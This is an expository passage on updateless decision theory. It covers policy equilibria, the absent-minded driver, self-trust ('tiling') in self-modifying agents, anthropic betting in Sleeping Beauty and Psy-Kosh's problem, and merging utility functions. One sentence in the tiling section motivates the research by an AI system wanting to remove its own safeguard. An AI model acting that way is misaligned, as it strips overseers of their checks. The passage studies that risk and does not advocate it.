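A later example from Demski and colleagues supports both sides. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If the two turns looked the same, UDT1 would press green both times. But because the agent knows which turn it is on, it can treat its other press as a separate decision. If it believes that the other press will probably be red, pressing red too can look better, and it may end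 up with $5. Demski said that UDT1.1 selects the better equilibrium. But Slepnev said that if UDT1 relies on proofs, it can't prove that either button leads to a particular prize, so it can reach an equilibrium only by luck.

### Why the best policy is an equilibrium

Let π = (π₁, ..., πₙ) list the policies that n choosers follow, and let V(π) be the expected utility of the result under their shared prior. In a common-interest problem, everyone wants to maximize V. Let π* be a list of policies with the highest V. If one chooser switches to another policy while the others keep theirs, the new list cannot have a higher V than π*. Nobody can gain by switching alone, so π* is a Nash equilibrium.

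The choosers can be different people, copies of one agent, or the same agent making different observations. The proof requires them all to rank the results in the same way and to keep using the prior, but it doesn't require a separable utility. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on tails no longer ranks policies by V and prefers to refuse to pay.

But an equilibrium need not be the best policy. Pressing red twice is an equilibrium, since changing one press to green reduces the payoff from $5 to nothing, but pressing green twice is better. Wei Dai's problem has a less obvious example. If each copy tosses a fair coin to choose its answer, the expected total is $10, compared with $20 for AB. Neither copy can raise the expected total by changing alone, because the other copy's answer will still differ from its own half the time.

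Slepnev originally claimed in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that an agent can follow the best joint policy without assuming that the other players use UDT. They don't have to be copies of the agent, because any rational player with the same utility function has no incentive to deviate. He had told people for years that nobody could use UDT in real life, since the usual version requires proving detailed theorems about other people's minds, but this version doesn't require such proofs. He would also extend the idea to a group of players with different utility functions, if they can jointly guarantee each member's highest possible expected utility. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players value the same outcome differently.

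A commenter pointed out that the argument justifies assuming the others will follow the best policy, but doesn't make the assumption unnecessary. If the others have settled on something else, being the only one to follow the best policy may be a mistake, just as pressing green is a mistake when the other press is red. Slepnev accepted this and said he was very unsure about the whole idea.

Ties between the best policies can also cause players to fail. Suppose two strangers play Wei Dai's game, and player 1 aims for AB while player 2 aims for BA. Both policies are best, but the players chose different ones, so both answer A and get nothing. Slepnev's rule is to follow the simplest of the best equilibria, which works only if the players agree on which is simplest. Copies of one program agree automatically. Demski suggested that assuming a way to break ties already amounts to UDT1.1, while Slepnev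 regarded it as a technical assumption that every decision theory makes. Slepnev is right about a single agent, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good options it picks, but how strangers break ties can determine whether they win anything.

### The absent-minded driver

Slepnev also applied his argument to the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle about forgetting. A driver is on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when the driver reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

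He makes the same observation at both exits, so his policy can't treat them differently. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But he can also randomise. If he continues with probability p each time, he reaches the second exit and leaves there with probability p(1 − p), and he passes both with probability p². The expected utility is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

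This is more than he can get without randomising. Randomising can't help an agent that makes each observation at most once in each world, because the result is an average over definite policies, and the average can't exceed the best of them. The driver gains because he randomises afresh at each exit, so he has some chance of continuing at the first and leaving at the second. Tossing a coin once before setting off would give him only an average of 0 and 1.

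The proof that the best joint policy is an equilibrium doesn't apply directly, because it allows each chooser to switch independently. If the driver could do that, he would continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a value of 4. To see in what sense his policy is an equilibrium, replace him with two people who each decide at one exit. A fair coin determines who decides at which, and neither knows the result. If they continue with probabilities q and r, the expected utility is

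2q + 2r − 3qr.

When r is 2/3, this equals 4/3 whatever q is, so neither person can gain by changing alone. The same is true of the best policy whenever several interchangeable choosers have to follow a common one. If one of them could gain by switching alone, they could all gain by each switching with a small probability, so the common policy wouldn't have been the best.

The two people can do better if they agree in advance that one will always continue and the other will always leave. Half the time the one who continues comes first and they get 4, so their expected payoff is 2. The driver can't make such an agreement with himself, because nothing distinguishes his two turns. In Wei Dai's problem, the copies can use their numbers to get $20. Without the numbers, they could do no better than toss coins, for an expected total of $10.

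In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to a single player who remembers everything. The driver needs the full version of UDT because he forgets. His calculation does not use a probability of being at the first exit rather than the second.

### When an agent can trust its other choices

Comparing every policy in advance takes a lot of computation, and a realistic agent has to work out many of its answers as situations arise. Demski and colleagues therefore study when a UDT1 agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't want to change how it chooses. They say that a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it over time. They are interested in this because of AI safety, where a safeguard is of little use if the system wants to remove it.

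If utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action, so the agent never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict.

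A UDT1 agent has to trust its later choices, and sometimes it shouldn't. Suppose on its first turn with the red and green buttons, the agent can rewire itself to press green on its second turn. It has a good reason to rewire itself if it expects to press red otherwise. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They admit this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

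The main theorem replaces this with more specific assumptions. It assumes that a self-modifying action can fix the agent's answer to only one other observation, and that the action is worth exactly as much as combining that answer with an action that looks the same from outside. In the button example, the agent can therefore get at most $10 by rewiring itself, which is what the best pair of presses is worth.

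The next assumption, *Faith in Joint Argmax*, concerns the case where the agent's second press is whichever button belongs to the best pair, even if it doesn't know which button that is. ("Argmax" means the option that maximises some quantity.) The agent must expect this second press, together with the best first press, to be worth at least as much as the best pair, here $10. Another assumption, *Action Coordination*, requires the agent to be certain that the button that looks best considering the second turn alone also belongs to the best pair. The agent also knows that it will press whichever button looks best. The best first press is therefore worth at least $10 without any rewiring, so the agent has no reason to rewire itself.

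Action Coordination requires the agent to believe that its separate choices will add up to the best joint choice. An agent stuck on red violates this condition because red looks best on the second turn, but the best pair needs green. The theorem shows what such an agent would have to get right but doesn't provide a method for doing so.

Demski and colleagues also criticise Faith in Joint Argmax. Under this assumption, the agent needn't know what it will choose, but its estimate of how good the choice will be must be at least as high as if it did know. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

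A self-published follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption. It shows that if the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, provided the other assumptions hold. It then considers an agent that faces the same problem many times and learns what each pair of actions is worth. Under certain conditions on how the agent learns, its average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero. If the best value is clearly separated from the next best, the proportion of rounds where the agent chooses a best pair tends to 1.

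The follow-up's first full result still needs strong assumptions. At one of the two observations, a single action must be best whatever the agent does at the other. This is true if the value of a pair of actions is the sum of a separate value for each, but not in Wei Dai's problem or the button example, where the best action at one observation depends on the action at the other. The agent must also believe that its choice at one observation has no bearing on its choice at the other. Otherwise it may pick the worse action. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the other choice is favourable and 0.2 if it is unfavourable, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. A is better either way, but if the agent expects the unfavourable choice to accompany A and the favourable one to accompany B, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks B.

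The paper offers two ways to drop the assumption that the choices are independent. The first requires only that the agent's actual answer be best against every answer it might give elsewhere, so the agent may settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. In the second, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of the rounds. It then does as well on average as the best pair, provided the payoffs stay stable from round to round. The payoffs need no special structure, but the agent can't learn this way if Omega visits only once.

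The learning agent also keeps an estimate for every pair of actions and picks the pair with the highest estimate. This is a small version of UDT1.1's search over policies, so the result doesn't show that an agent can safely choose its answers one at a time.

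## Copies of one agent and the odds they should bet at

In Wei Dai's coordination problem, each copy knows its number. If the copies don't know which one they are, it is unclear what odds each should accept in a bet. Philosophers call uncertainty about who, where or when one is *indexical uncertainty*, and reasoning from one's own existence or position *anthropic reasoning*.

### When both outcomes happen

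The independence axiom seems reasonable when an agent is uncertain which world is actual, because only one of the possible outcomes happens. When an agent is uncertain which copy it is, both outcomes happen and can interact, as they do with the vaccine buttons. Wei Dai adds in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that defining each outcome as everything that happens in the world doesn't help, because a mixture of two outcomes would then assign two different histories to the same world.

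In a small game that shows the problem, two players wake in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room is theirs. Each has three buttons, labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". The players win $100 each if the buttons they press stand for different numbers, and nothing otherwise. Players who reason alike press the same button, so they win nothing with "1" or "2" and $100 each with "my room number".

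A player who thinks the two rooms are equally likely can treat "my room number" as an even mixture of the other two buttons, since it gives 1 in one room and 2 in the other. The buttons "1" and "2" are equally good, so by the axiom the mixture should be no better than either, but it is worth $100 more. Tossing a coin to choose between "1" and "2" also gives each player even odds of naming either number, but the two players' numbers differ only half the time. The mother with one treat has the same preference pattern, except that her two outcomes belong to different worlds.

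Wei Dai concluded that the "probability of being at a location" needs a meaning tied to decisions, and that without one it isn't clear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over it. Nesov replied that the agent should choose a whole strategy. Indexical uncertainty then only means that the agent must act the same way in situations it can't tell apart, as the absent-minded driver must. With this approach, the three buttons are worth $0, $0 and $100 to each player, and nobody needs a probability of being in room 1.

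### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known problem of this kind is Sleeping Beauty. She goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

*Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing. *Thirders*, named for the 1/3 they give to heads, say 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) states the general rule behind each answer. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then reasons as if picked at random from the observers in it. Only observers in a chosen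 *reference class* count, and here that class contains Beauty's wakings. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an observer reasons as if picked at random from all the observers who might exist, which makes a world more probable the more observers it contains.

If someone tells Beauty that it is Monday, SSA raises her probability of heads to 2/3, and SIA raises it to 1/2. As Armstrong notes, the standard rule for updating doesn't allow the probability to be 1/2 both before and after she hears this, though many people would like it to be.

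Now suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the wakings apart, so her policy is a single highest price. If she buys at price x, she loses x on heads, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up her winnings, the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. If she averages her winnings over her wakings, it is worth

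½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so she should pay up to 1/2. These prices match the thirder's and the halfer's probabilities of tails, although both calculations give the coin a probability of 1/2. They differ only in how Beauty values the pair of gains on tails. If she counts that pair k times as much as a single gain of the same size, her highest price is k/(1 + k), which can be anything between 0 and 1.

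The rules of the bet also matter. Suppose the experimenters sell her only one ticket per experiment, and only if she agrees to buy at every waking. She should then pay no more than 1/2 for it, even if she adds up her winnings. This is why Slepnev could cite the problem against Garrabrant's account of which facts it is appropriate to assign probabilities to.

In a thousand runs of the experiment, there are about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If Beauty always guesses tails, she is correct at two thirds of her wakings but in only half of the experiments, so repeating the experiment doesn't settle who is right.

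Some philosophers have tried to refute halfers with a Dutch book. On Sunday a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking he offers one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who evaluates each bet separately considers them all fair. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she ends up $5 poorer either way. But if she averages her waking bets, she ends up $5 ahead on tails, so the loss is no longer certain. Armstrong objects that such arguments assume an answer to how much Beauty at one waking cares about herself at the other, and he concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

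### Probabilities and prices

An observer can't work out what Beauty believes just from what she will pay. If she adds up her winnings, her highest price depends both on her probability of tails and on whether she assumes that buying now means buying at her other waking too.

| | Probability of tails 1/2 | Probability of tails 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| She counts only the present ticket | 1/2 | 2/3 |
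| She assumes she buys at both wakings | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The row that counts only the present ticket follows causal decision theory, and the other row follows evidential decision theory. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA. Here both agents pay up to 2/3, which is also the maximum price under the best policy.

The agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) and SIA counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. At a price of 75 cents, it buys the ticket and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that SIA has its own justification as a rule of belief, and that a poor fit with EDT doesn't show that such a rule makes no sense. This is a fair defence of the belief, but it doesn't prevent the loss. Someone who accepts SIA can still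 choose the ticket price by comparing policies.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong calls his approach *anthropic decision theory* and presents it as the anthropic version of UDT. He leaves open what Beauty should believe and uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, her utility function, and the fact that her copies decide alike. On Sunday she can work out what her later selves should pay and commit them to paying it, as long as they remember the commitment and share her preferences.

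Some versions have no Sunday, such as the *incubator* version, in which a coin toss determines whether a machine creates one person or two, in identical rooms. Armstrong assumes that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same, so the people in the rooms should pay what a Sunday self would have chosen for them. He defends this by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten her life before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back while she decides. She seems to have no reason to buy them. This argument is persuasive if the copies share an aim, but if they don't, DiGiovanni's objection applies, because no earlier self existed to make a commitment for them.

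Selfish copies are the hard case because each wants the money for herself. Armstrong also assumes that two problems call for the same choice if they offer the same possible joint decisions with the same utilities for each agent. He calls the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. The table gives Beauty's utilities if everyone buys at price x.

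| World | Probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever exists on heads, since that person is just like her. Both are indifferent to Snow White on tails. An agent that values money only for what it does for a cause pays up to 2/3, like the agent that adds up welfare.

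Calling an agent "selfish" therefore doesn't determine a price until we know which possible people count as oneself. Armstrong thinks selfishness is an unstable concept, because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

The price for an agent that averages welfare also depends on who else it includes. If the world contains m other people she cares about, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + m) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + m) on heads. The two are equal when

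x = (2 + 2m)/(4 + 3m).

The price is 1/2 with nobody else, 4/7 with one other person and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of other people grows. SSA gives the same numbers as the probability of tails if we add the same m people to the reference class. Critics of SSA complain that the choice of reference class seems arbitrary. Armstrong observes that average utilitarians, who want to maximise average welfare, have a very similar problem, because their decisions change with the population they consider.

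These results require identical copies. For agents that differ, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both believe it. For identical copies, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because copies who believe it still reason the same way and reach the same decision. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

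For example, suppose each agent is devoted to the same cause but has an independent even chance of valuing a ticket at 5 cents more than it pays. At prices below 2/3 of a dollar, or more than 5 cents above it, the agents can safely assume they will decide alike. Between those prices, an agent that values the ticket more would buy on that assumption and one that doesn't would refuse, so the assumption could turn out false. Neither kind of agent therefore buys. When agents differ in what they want, they also need a way to divide the gains from cooperating, which Armstrong's theory does not provide.

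### Psy-Kosh's problem

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a problem with the same difficulty but no copies and no forgetting. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. An experimenter puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin, then randomly picks one of them to be a "decider" on heads, or nine on tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

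In advance, a policy of saying "yea" is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550, so "nay" is better. But becoming a decider is evidence about the coin. The chance of becoming one is 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so the probability of tails rises to 0.9. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* discusses where the mistake lies.

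The probability of 0.9 is correct. One commenter had an outsider choose instead of the deciders. The outsider opens one door and sees whether the person behind it is a decider. If so, the outsider should say "yea" and can expect $910. But if a host who knows the result of the coin toss always opens a decider's door, the outsider learns nothing about the coin, and "yea" is worth $550. The deciders as a group are in the same position as the outsider in the second case, because at least one person is told "you are a decider" however the coin lands.

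Several commenters objected that the $910 figure assumes the other deciders will say "yea". If everyone else is going to say "nay", a lone "yea" brings $100 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is $10, compared with $700 for "nay". If everyone else is going to say "yea", the expected values are $910 for "yea" and $70 for "nay". Each decider therefore does best to match the others. Unanimous "yea" and unanimous "nay" are both Nash equilibria, and updating alone doesn't determine which one the group should choose.

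A decider could instead assume that the others will reason as she does, so that her answer settles theirs. But then it also settles what they say when she isn't a decider, which is half the time. In those cases the coin probably landed heads, and "yea" is worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is $550, the value of the policy in advance. The mistake is to count the other deciders' answers only when she is a decider.

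Another commenter got the right answer by dividing responsibility for the donation equally among the deciders. "Yea" is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110, and "nay" is worth $70 + $70 = $140. This works because dividing by nine on tails cancels the factor of nine by which updating favoured tails. It seems to be only a convenient way to do the calculation, since on tails any one of the nine could prevent the whole donation.

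There is also a version in which $910 is the right number. Suppose each decider keeps the money, so that on tails nine people get $1,000 each if they all say "yea". From the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know their role, "yea" is worth

½ × 0.1 × $100 + ½ × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455,

and "nay" is worth $350. Dividing both by the one-half chance of becoming a decider gives $910 and $700. The coin and the evidence are as before, but these people should say "yea" because each of them values a different part of the combined outcome.

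### From many deciders to none

A LessWrong post from July 2026 treats counterfactual mugging as a limiting case of Psy-Kosh's problem. Ten copies of an agent share a bank account. Omega gives a green marble to nine of them if a fair coin lands tails, and to one of them if it lands heads. Omega then offers the holders a single deal that costs the account $1 on tails and pays it $5 on heads. The policy of accepting has an expected value of ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. A holder who updates on having a green marble gives tails a probability of 0.9, values the deal at 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40, and refuses.

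If we raise the share of copies that get a marble on tails and lower the share on heads, the policy is still worth $2, but the updated value falls towards −$1. At the limit, the problem becomes counterfactual mugging with smaller sums, because no copy holds a marble on heads and Omega has to predict what a holder would have said.

Anyone who would accept with ten copies but refuse Omega needs to explain why the cases differ. They can answer that with ten copies, a holder might be the one in the heads world, whereas the agent that Omega asks for money knows it is in the tails world. One reply is that Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent, so the agent being asked could be the simulation in the heads world. But a simulated agent has a reason to pay only if it cares about the bank balance of the agent outside the simulation.

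The agent that refuses can therefore also be described as an updateless agent that gives no weight to worlds where nobody asks it for money. In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein accepted that the argument for the updateless policy must address the possibility that updating may be reinterpreted as a choice of utility function.

### Learning how to weight copies

Slepnev argues in *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) that evidence can favour one way of weighting an agent's copies over another, even if the right odds depend on the weighting. In his game, an event with odds of 1 to N turns the player into N² copies, and otherwise the player isn't copied. Before the outcome is known, the player chooses to receive either a dollar for each copy if the event happens or one dollar if it doesn't. Nobody forgets anything, and everyone who exists after one round plays the next.

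For N = 10, the event has probability 1/11 and produces 100 copies. Under SSA, the probability of being copied is 1/11. Under SIA, the two outcomes have weights 100 × 1/11 and 1 × 10/11, so the probability is 10/11. Slepnev considers an updateless agent whose caring measure weights each copy's welfare at the end of the game by the mean of that copy's SSA and SIA probabilities. In a single round the two bets tie, because the average of 1/11 and 10/11 is 1/2. Since the weights never change, we might expect the agent to remain undecided.

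But consider a player who remembers being copied in the first round. This player's choice affects only people with that memory, who have 10/11 of the SIA weight but just 1/11 of the SSA weight. For the second round, the weight on being copied again is proportional to

10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11 = 101/121,

and the weight on staying single is proportional to

10/11 × 1/11 + 1/11 × 10/11 = 20/121.

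So the player bets on being copied, at odds of about five to one. A player who stayed single in the first round bets on staying single, at the same odds. In later rounds each player bets on the outcome they remember more often, so someone copied five times and left single three times bets on being copied. As in Wei Dai's urn, a memory matters because it determines which worlds the agent's choice can affect.

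Slepnev compares this to a game in which someone secretly tosses a coin at the start to decide whether SSA or SIA will select the copy that the player becomes. The player gradually learns how the coin landed. The copying game has no such coin, and Slepnev grants that we can't tell, from a neutral standpoint, what the agent is learning.

Suppose 1,100 people play one round. The event happens to about 100 of them, who become 10,000 copies, and the other 1,000 stay single. The 10,000 now act as if SIA were right, and the 1,000 act as if SSA were right. All of them can know these figures, and none has made a mistake. If they keep playing, Slepnev says, most of the agents at the end will believe SIA, but most descendants of most of the original people will believe SSA. Each player has learned their own position among the copies and apparently nothing else, because people in the two groups can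 agree on every fact about the game and still bet differently.

A commenter raised the related doubt that fixed weights can imitate any kind of updating. If each coin toss in a series makes a copy of an agent on tails, the agent could value money its copies receive just after heads, tails, heads, but value it much less after the next toss, however that toss lands. If we read its weights as probabilities, the agent seems confident after the third toss and certain to be less confident after the fourth. A Bayesian can't expect its confidence to fall, because its present confidence must equal its expected future confidence. Slepnev's agent looks Bayesian because its weights are a mixture of two consistent rules.

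The agent can also learn only what its mixture already contains. Slepnev notes that adding a third rule, under which the player cares only about the body that continues from before the copying, would make some players seem to learn that rule. An agent with a fixed mixture of utility functions could seem to learn its values in the same way.

Slepnev hoped that the actual history of the Earth's population might already favour SSA or SIA. When a reader asked what sort of evidence he meant, he said he had no new kind to offer and was still very confused. He thought the closest anyone could come to the experiment with present technology was a Sleeping Beauty study with a 10-to-1 coin and 100 times as many wakings on the unlikely side. The participant would shift by a factor of ten towards SSA or SIA, but only until the study ended.

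He also suggested using the result to define selfishness. An agent could start with a mixture of kinds of selfishness and let its memories determine which one it acts on. A designer would then not have to choose between Armstrong's physical and psychological definitions, but would still have to choose the initial weights.

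## Merging several utility functions into one

An agent that starts with a mixture of kinds of selfishness, as Slepnev suggested, needs a weight for each kind. Two separate agents also need weights if they want to hand everything over to a single successor. Slepnev describes this successor in the comments on *Complete Class*. Suppose one agent has the utility function U over combined outcomes and the other has V. He claims that any Pareto-optimal merger behaves like an agent with the utility function

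aU + bV

for some a and b. He adds that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b".

If a and b are both positive, any policy that maximises aU + bV is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. Slepnev needs the converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some such sum, and this requires a further assumption.

### Harsanyi's theorem

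The claim is closely related to a theorem from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves states it exactly in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Each person ranks the lotteries, and there is also an overall ranking. All of these rankings must obey the axioms of expected utility. One lottery must also be at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Under these conditions, the overall ranking follows the expected value of a sum of utilities, one for each person.

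The theorem shows only that the sum works for *some* choice of utility functions. A person's ranking of lotteries doesn't determine the scale of their utility function, so if we choose the scales arbitrarily, we need weights in the sum to correct for them.

Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves defended Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory supplied one. Two agents who want to merge can ignore this dispute, because they only need to know which lotteries each prefers.

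Harsanyi assumes that the merged agent ranks every lottery by expected utility, whereas Slepnev only requires it to pick a policy that nobody can improve on. The mother with one treat satisfies Slepnev's condition but not Harsanyi's. If each child's utility is the chance of getting the treat, tossing a coin and giving the treat to either child outright all have the highest possible equal-weight sum, but she strictly prefers the toss. No weighted sum of the children's chances is higher for the toss than for both outright gifts.

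### Why the merger needs a coin

Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, have only three policies to choose from, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), with Ann's utility first. The last is Pareto-optimal, since each alternative is worse for one of them. But it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities. With weights a for Ann and b for Bob, the three sums are 3a, 3b and a + b, and the larger of 3a and 3b is always at least 1.5 × (a + b). So Slepnev's claim is false if these are the only policies.

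If Ann and Bob can toss a coin to choose between the first two policies, each expects 1.5, which is better than 1. If they can mix policies in any proportion, the separating-line argument behind the complete class theorem gives weights for every Pareto-optimal policy. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) explicitly assumes that policies can be mixed. The merged agent can use random numbers drawn at the start to choose a policy once and for all, and these numbers affect the environment only through the agent's actions.

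Slepnev presented his setting as one without probabilities, but merging the utility functions reintroduces lotteries. An agent that knows the combined outcome of every policy only needs to rank those outcomes, so we could change the third policy's utilities from 1 to 2 without changing what Ann or Bob would choose alone. The policy would then be worth (2, 2), which has the highest equal-weight sum. If we allowed such changes, we could make any Pareto-optimal policy maximise a sum, and the claim would be empty. To rule them out, we need to know something about preferences over lotteries, such as that Ann prefers an even chance of her best or worst outcome to the third policy.

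The coin also causes a problem, as it did in the complete class argument, if each side counts as a separate world. Suppose Ann and Bob both judge a policy by its worst world. The toss gives each of them 3 on one side and 0 on the other, so they both value it at 0. This makes (1, 1) Pareto-optimal again, and it still doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Slepnev's claim therefore requires both agents to average over the merger's coin, even if they don't average over anything else. The matching agent meets this condition when it values a toss between whole lists by the toss's expected utility.

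In a later comment, Slepnev expects that realistic agents will rarely need the coin, because their preferences are more complex than wanting as much of one cake as possible. Suppose Ann and Bob share a cake, and each values a share s at √s. If we plot Ann's utility U against Bob's utility V, the Pareto-optimal splits form a quarter circle. Maximising aU + bV gives Ann a²/(a² + b²) of the cake, so equal weights split it evenly and weights of 2 to 1 give her four fifths. Each split is the unique best choice for one ratio of weights, so the merged agent can choose it without the coin.

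### Flat parts of the frontier

If Ann and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, the Pareto-optimal splits form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight, and every split ties if the weights are equal.

Slepnev suggests three ways of reaching points on such a frontier. Maximising a weighted sum is enough to reach corners. A second rule can break ties, for example "maximise U + V, and among the policies that tie, maximise U". The two agents can also toss a coin to decide which of these rules the merged agent will follow. Jessica Taylor asked why the tie-breaking rule was necessary, since any point on a flat face is a mixture of its corners. Slepnev had in mind a frontier that passes smoothly from a flat part into a curve. The point where the two parts meet isn't a corner, and any weighted sum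 that reaches its maximum there has the same value along the whole flat part. Taylor agreed, and Slepnev granted that this case doesn't matter "if things are finite enough".

On a flat part of the Pareto frontier, the coin toss is part of the agreement to merge, not part of the merged agent's values. An agent that maximises U + V is indifferent between giving Ann the cake, giving it to Bob, and tossing a coin for it, although Ann and Bob do care before they merge.

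### Weights that come after the bargain

Taylor's deeper objection to the complete class theorem also applies to these weights, since they may fit a bargain only after the fact. Her example is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement.

Suppose Ann keeps a quarter of the cake if the talks fail, and the rest spoils. If both bargainers value cake in proportion to its size, Nash's solution maximises (s − 0.25) × (1 − s), where s is Ann's share, and gives her five eighths. If she had nothing to fall back on, she would get half. The weights are equal in both cases, so her larger share in the first doesn't come from them.

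On the curved frontier, the weights do differ. With the same fallback, Ann gets about 71% of the cake. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.84 and Bob's from 0 to 0.54. The weights that select this split are about 1.57 to 1 in Ann's favour, because under Nash's solution each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. But we only know the gains, and therefore the weights, once we have found the bargain. Demski said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy with bargaining suggests.

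Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that both agents would agree to the merger. Critch points out that the policy of serving player 1 and ignoring player 2 is Pareto-optimal. He adds that a player may exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement to get a higher weight.

The weights also depend on the scales. If we double all of Ann's utilities, her preferences and the Nash bargain stay the same, but her weight halves. One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best before adding them up. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this rule relative utilitarianism. Under this rule, the weights depend on which outcomes are listed. If Ann's utilities run from 0 to 10 and we add an outcome worth −10 to her, her preferences among the original outcomes count half as much, even if nobody would choose the new one.

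### Merging agents with different beliefs

So far Ann and Bob have disagreed only about who should get the cake. Now suppose there are two worlds with one cake in each. Ann gives world 1 a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and both value cake in proportion to its size. If Ann gets x₁ of the cake in world 1 and x₂ of the cake in world 2, then

U = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, and
V = 0.2(1 − x₁) + 0.8(1 − x₂).

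With equal weights the sum is

U + V = 1 + 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂.

The merged agent therefore gives Ann the whole cake in world 1 and Bob the whole cake in world 2. Each of them expects 0.8 of a cake, compared with 0.5 from an even split in both worlds. Any ratio of weights between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 leads to the same policy.

The merged agent's utility is separable, but it has no natural probability for world 1. A cake for Ann contributes 0.8 in world 1 and 0.2 in world 2, while a cake for Bob contributes 0.2 in world 1 and 0.8 in world 2. If Ann's cake is equally valuable in both worlds, world 1 must be four times as likely as world 2, but if Bob's cake is, world 2 must be four times as likely as world 1. The merged agent therefore violates Savage's condition that an outcome has the same value in every world, even though Ann and Bob each satisfy it.

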